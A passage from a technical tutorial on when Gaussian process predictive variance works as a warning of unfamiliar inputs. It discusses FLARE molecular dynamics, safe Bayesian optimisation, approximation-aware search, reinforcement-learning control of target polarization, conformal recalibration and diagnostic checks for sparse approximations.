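The fitted noise rose sharply when the aluminium melted, and because the threshold is tied to the noise, the program then tolerated more function variance. Some extra tolerance is reasonable because forces vary more in a liquid. But the rule would be dangerous with a sparse model that overestimates the noise. In the earlier example with eight observations and one inducing point, the fitted noise variance was 1.54 and the signal variance was 1. The function standard deviation could never exceed 1, so it would always stay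 below the noise standard deviation of 1.24, and the program would never call DFT again.

A looser threshold can also delay the warning. For silver iodide, Vandermause and colleagues set the threshold at twice the noise standard deviation. After they raised the temperature, 1.1 picoseconds passed before the next DFT call, which they attribute partly to the threshold. The resulting model still reproduced a known change of crystal structure between 400 and 450 kelvin, close to the measured transition temperature of 420 kelvin.

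They also tested how the variance behaves far outside the data. They trained a model on an aluminium crystal with atoms displaced by up to 5% of the lattice spacing, then tested it on displacements of up to 50%. The function standard deviation rose above the noise level beyond 5%, as it should, but came close to its maximum beyond 20%. At 50%, the average force component was 28.6 eV/Å, compared with 0.50 eV/Å in training, and the model substantially underestimated its errors. The standard deviation would still have worked as a warning, which only requires it to cross the threshold, but it would have been badly misleading as an error bar.

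An earlier program by Li, Kermode and De Vita ran DFT to measure its errors because the variance of its GP did not track them. FLARE's variance did track its own errors in the tests on displaced atoms. Directly counting the large errors that the variance failed to flag would require running DFT on a random sample of the steps that FLARE accepted.

### Acting only where a bound promises safety

A missed alarm in FLARE distorts a simulation, but when a GP is used to choose settings for a medical device or a robot, a missed alarm can injure someone or break the robot. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) therefore introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that forbids every input until the model can certify it as safe, rather than allowing it until the variance is too high. One application in the paper was choosing patterns of electrical stimulation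 for patients with spinal cord injuries.

SafeOpt looks for the input with the highest value of an unknown function f, but it may only try inputs where f is at least h. It starts from a few inputs known to be safe. The user also supplies a Lipschitz constant L, the steepest rate at which f can change. For each certified input x, the GP gives a lower bound l(x), which is the mean minus a multiple of the function standard deviation. The algorithm then certifies a new input x′ if

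l(x) − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h

for some certified x. Among the certified inputs that could be the best or could help to certify others, it tries the one with the widest interval.

Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input tried is safe. The proof needs a known upper limit on the function's norm, a measure of size defined by the kernel. As in the earlier worst-case bounds, a function with norm 10 can be ten standard deviations from the mean even without noise, and noise means the intervals must be wider still. With signal variance 1, noise variance 0.01 and δ = 0.01, the intervals in the original theorem extend more than 470 standard deviations from the mean by the tenth step. An algorithm with intervals this wide would hardly ever certify a new input as safe.

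Users replaced the multiple with a small constant. In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) used 2 when tuning a quadrotor's controller. They also dropped the Lipschitz constant, which they saw as one more parameter to tune, and certified an input whenever its own lower bound was above the limit. They reported no failures in their experiments.

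Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, tested how this shortcut affects safety. They generated 100 random functions of norm 10 and drew 10,000 datasets from each, with the GP using the same kernel as the functions. On average, the function left the band of two standard deviations somewhere in 2,727 of the 10,000 datasets. The standard deviation of that count was 3,882, close to the largest possible for such an average. The band must therefore have failed almost always for some functions and rarely for others, so its success on a few problems is weak evidence that it will hold on the next. The training inputs covered only a quarter of the interval on which the researchers checked the band.

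They then ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on a single function, with noise variance 0.01 and a target failure rate of at most 1%.

| Multiple of the standard deviation | Runs that tried an unsafe input |
|---|---|
| Constant 2 | 2,862 |
| Computed from a norm of 2.5, which is too small | 1,338 |
| Computed from the true norm | 0 |

The last two rows use a more recent formula, which adds a noise term, computed from the data, to the norm and gives far narrower intervals than the 2015 theorem. But it still needs the norm, and Fiedler and colleagues could find no practical way to derive an upper limit on it from what engineers know about their systems. A deliberately high guess makes the intervals so wide that exploration can stop. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) concludes that algorithms of this type cannot currently ensure safety in practice while they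 depend on such a limit.

Fiedler and colleagues' own remedy, LoSBO, takes the GP out of the safety decision. It certifies x′ if some measurement y, taken at x, satisfies

y − E − L·(distance from x to x′) ≥ h,

where E is the largest possible measurement error. If y = 1, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0.5, every input within 0.2 of x is safe. The GP variance now only decides which certified input to try next, so a wrong lengthscale can waste experiments but cannot cause an unsafe one. An engineer is more likely to know a maximum slope than a norm. If the slope is wrong, though, the guarantee is void, and LoSBO has no proof that it will eventually find the best reachable input.

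Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, instead estimate the norm from data, with statistical guarantees. They tested their algorithm on physics simulators and a real inverted pendulum, and report better safety and performance than existing methods. Any such estimate has to assume something about the unexplored part of the function, because finitely many measurements in a safe region are compatible with functions of arbitrarily large norm. A function can vary slowly in that region and still change sharply outside it.

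These guarantees are all for exact GPs. Sparse approximations add another way for an unsafe input to be certified as safe. In the earlier example with one observation y = 1 and one inducing point, the SGPR mean minus two standard deviations is 1.53 at the inducing point. The rule used on the flying robot would therefore certify that point as safe for any limit below 1.53. Under the exact posterior, the function value there has a 28% chance of being below zero.

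### Searching for the best input

Ordinary Bayesian optimisation has no safety limit. A common rule is to try the input with the highest expected improvement, which is the average of max(f(x) − y*, 0) under the posterior, where y* is the best value found so far. A high variance raises this average because it makes values of f(x) far above y* more likely.

A missed alarm therefore steers the search away from an input worth measuring. If the mean at an untried input is 0.5 below y* and the function standard deviation is 1, the expected improvement is 0.20. If the approximation shrinks that standard deviation to 0.2, the expected improvement falls to 0.0004, about 500 times smaller. The search will go elsewhere and never collect the measurement that would reveal the mistake. A false alarm at a well-measured input sends the search back to where it has already been.

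*Approximation-Aware Bayesian Optimization* (Maus, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives a one-dimensional example with four inducing points. Most of the data lie on the left, while the promising region on the right has few points. Maximizing the ELBO favors a good fit to all the data, so the inducing points go to the left, and the expected improvement peaks in the wrong place compared with the exact GP.

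Their remedy trains the approximation for the decision. They choose the next input x and the approximate posterior q together by maximising

ELBO + E[log u(x, f)],

where u is the usefulness of trying x if the function is f, and the average is under q. For expected improvement, u is a smoothed version of max(f(x) − y*, 0) that is always positive, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The second term makes it worthwhile to spend inducing points where a good decision depends on them.

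Maus and colleagues compared their method with ordinary SVGP on eight problems with 6 to 256 inputs and up to 80,000 function evaluations, including landing a simulated spacecraft and designing molecules. Averaged over 20 runs, their method almost always did better and often needed only a small fraction of the evaluations to reach the same result. It also beat a version of SVGP that places the inducing points specifically for Bayesian optimisation. Refitting q(u) alone gave nearly the whole benefit on a 180-input problem based on DNA data, but on one of the molecule problems it helped to refit the inducing points and hyperparameters as well. The method takes more computation because it first fits an ordinary SVGP model and then refines it. It also needed several tricks to keep the optimisation stable.

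These scores measure the quality of the inputs found, so they show how much a poor approximation can harm a search. The refined posterior should not be used as a warning because, as Maus and colleagues point out, it approximates a posterior weighted by usefulness. If f(x) has mean 0 and variance 1 and the best value so far is 0, weighting by the plain improvement gives a distribution with mean 1.25 and variance 0.43, which understates the uncertainty about f(x). To measure that uncertainty, the user can keep the ordinary SVGP fit, which the method computes anyway.

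### Recognising unfamiliar operating conditions

In *Reinforcement Learning Techniques for the Optimization of Target Polarization in Nuclear Physics* (October 2026), Kasparian, Jeske and colleagues use the variance both to detect unfamiliar conditions and to steer a controller away from them. At Jefferson Lab, a particle accelerator in Virginia, physicists scatter electrons from targets of frozen ammonia whose nuclear spins point the same way. The beam gradually damages the target, and this alignment, called polarization, decays. Operators adjust a microwave frequency by trial and error to slow the decay. The researchers trained models to predict the polarization from the frequency, the beam current and the radiation dose.

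They compared an exact GP with a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance, both fitted to data from one target sample of 921 events. A third model, a GP with random Fourier features, used 5,617 events from three samples. On held-out events, the exact GP and the network were about equally well calibrated, with areas of 0.037 and 0.044, respectively, between their calibration curves and the ideal line.

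Kasparian and colleagues tested the models outside the training data, which for the first sample covered frequencies from 140.098 to 140.182 GHz. They took the real sequence of events and gradually moved the frequency beyond either end of that range. The GP's uncertainty kept growing as the frequency moved further out, while the network's stayed moderate and did not clearly mark the change. The calibration scores had not revealed this difference.

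The network was a weak baseline because its variance output is only a fitted noise level. An ensemble of networks would have been a stronger one. The test had no measured polarizations at the artificial frequencies, so it shows that the uncertainty rose but not whether it rose by the right amount. The random-feature model's uncertainty also rose substantially, which is encouraging given the risk of variance starvation, but the test covered only one input variable and one set of features.

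Kasparian and colleagues then trained a controller by reinforcement learning inside a simulation built from each GP. The main part of the reward was the predicted polarization minus three standard deviations. With the exact GP, the controller stayed close to the operators' past actions and did no better than they had, because the reward penalised it for going anywhere else. With the random-feature model, it achieved 33% more cumulative polarization than the operators, although Kasparian and colleagues report an almost twofold improvement in the abstract.

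Missed alarms do the most harm here because the same model both trained and scored the controller. Maximising the mean minus three standard deviations favours inputs with a high mean and a low variance. If the model is overconfident anywhere within the controller's reach, training will tend to steer the controller there, and the simulation will show a gain. The allowed frequencies spanned 0.75 GHz, about nine times the range in the first sample's data, though the other samples may cover more of the allowed range. Only a trial on a real target can show how much of the 33% is real.

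### Recalibration and conformal prediction

Users often recalibrate a model's uncertainty after training, most simply by multiplying every predictive variance by one constant chosen on held-out data. The constant that maximizes the Gaussian log-likelihood on those data is the average of e²/t, where e is the error and t is the total predictive variance. If the average is 4, the errors are about twice as large as the predicted standard deviations, so the intervals should be twice as wide.

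The recalibration constant is estimated in explored regions and can make the variance too small elsewhere. In the example with eight observations, new measurements at the observed inputs have an average squared error of 0.72, but SGPR's total variance there is 2.36. Recalibration multiplies all the variances by 0.31, which corrects them at those inputs. Far from the data, where the correct total variance is 1.01, it lowers SGPR's value from 2.54 to 0.77, so the model goes from underconfident to overconfident.

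Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that does not depend on the model being right. One version works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 calibration cases that played no part in training.
2. For each, divide the absolute error by the predicted standard deviation.
3. Sort these 99 scores and take the 95th smallest, q.
4. For a new case, report the mean plus or minus q standard deviations.

If the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, so the interval contains the true value at least 95% of the time. This holds for any model, however bad its variance, because a bad variance leads to a large q.

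The argument fails when the new case comes from a different distribution than the calibration data, because its score is then no longer equally likely to take each rank among the calibration scores. If calibration on well-covered inputs gives q = 2, the interval at the overconfident inducing point in the one-observation example still contains the true function value less than a fifth of the time. Even without such a shift, the 95% coverage is only an average over inputs.

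A weighted version of conformal prediction allows for a change in the distribution of inputs. It weights each case by the ratio of how common its input is in use to how common it is in the calibration data. In an empty region this ratio is very large or infinite, and the method then returns an infinitely wide interval. That width correctly reflects the lack of data, but it comes from the ratio, which the user has to know or estimate, not from the GP.

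Another option is to calibrate on whole regions. If a user keeps 19 regions out of training and records the largest score in each, the largest of those 19 scores gives an interval that covers every tested case in a twentieth region with 95% probability. This requires that any of the 20 regions could equally well have been the new one. Factories or hospitals might meet that condition, but the edge of the input space usually does not, because the user has no similar regions to calibrate on.

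### Checking a fitted model

Five checks cover most of the errors that make the variance unreliable as a warning. They need some computation but little or no new data.

We can test the alarm by **holding out whole regions**, both a gap inside the data and a strip at the edge, and refitting everything, including the hyperparameters and inducing points. Sorting by one input, as Pescador-Barrios and colleagues did, is an easy way to make such a split. We can then compare the share of held-out cases that the alarm flags, and the errors on those it doesn't flag, with the results from a random split of the same size. The car surrogate would have done badly on this test, since its function standard deviation barely rose on estates.

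The earlier check for an inflated noise variance, which fits an exact GP to a random subset, also works for the lengthscale. If the exact GP uses the sparse model's hyperparameters, comparing the two models' function variances at chosen inputs isolates the error of the approximation.

Comparison with an exact GP conditioned on a random subset of the data can only show that a sparse variance is too large. With the same hyperparameters, the subset's variance is never below that of the exact posterior on all the data, so a sparse variance above it is certainly too large, but one below it may reflect the extra data. Conditioning the exact GP on the few thousand training cases nearest to the input instead can reveal variances that are too small and so fail to give a warning. If the kernel decays with distance and these cases include everything within several lengthscales, more distant data have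 little effect on the variance. A sparse variance far below this local value is then almost certainly too small.

One check is to plot the function variance, excluding noise, as a fraction of the prior variance, v(x)/k(x, x), along a line from the middle of the data into an empty region. With a kernel that decays with distance, this ratio should rise towards 1 within a few lengthscales. If it stays low, the lengthscale may be too long or there may be an inducing point nearby. If it rises but the total variance hardly changes, the noise variance is too large for the increase to show, and the warning should be based on the function variance instead.

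**Inducing points far from the data are worth inspecting.** The first step is to compute each point's distance to the nearest training input in fitted lengthscales. With a squared exponential kernel and low noise, the suspicious points are roughly one to three lengthscales away. The next step is to compare the function variance at those points with the local exact GP, and to move any point that fails the comparison onto a training input. For a GP on a neural network's features, the relevant distances are between features. This check cannot detect feature collapse, so such models also need a test on unfamiliar inputs.

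To check whether there are enough inducing points, one can double their number, M, and compare the function variance at a fixed set of inputs, including some in empty regions. The ELBO or the average test score can level off while these variances are still changing. The variances can rise or fall, since an extra inducing point lowers the variance at poorly covered data but can raise it at a neighbouring inducing point. Comparing them with the hyperparameters fixed shows the effect of the approximation alone, and repeating the comparison with retraining shows whether the noise variance and lengthscale also shift. For a warning, M is large enough when doubling it again no longer moves any of these inputs across the threshold.
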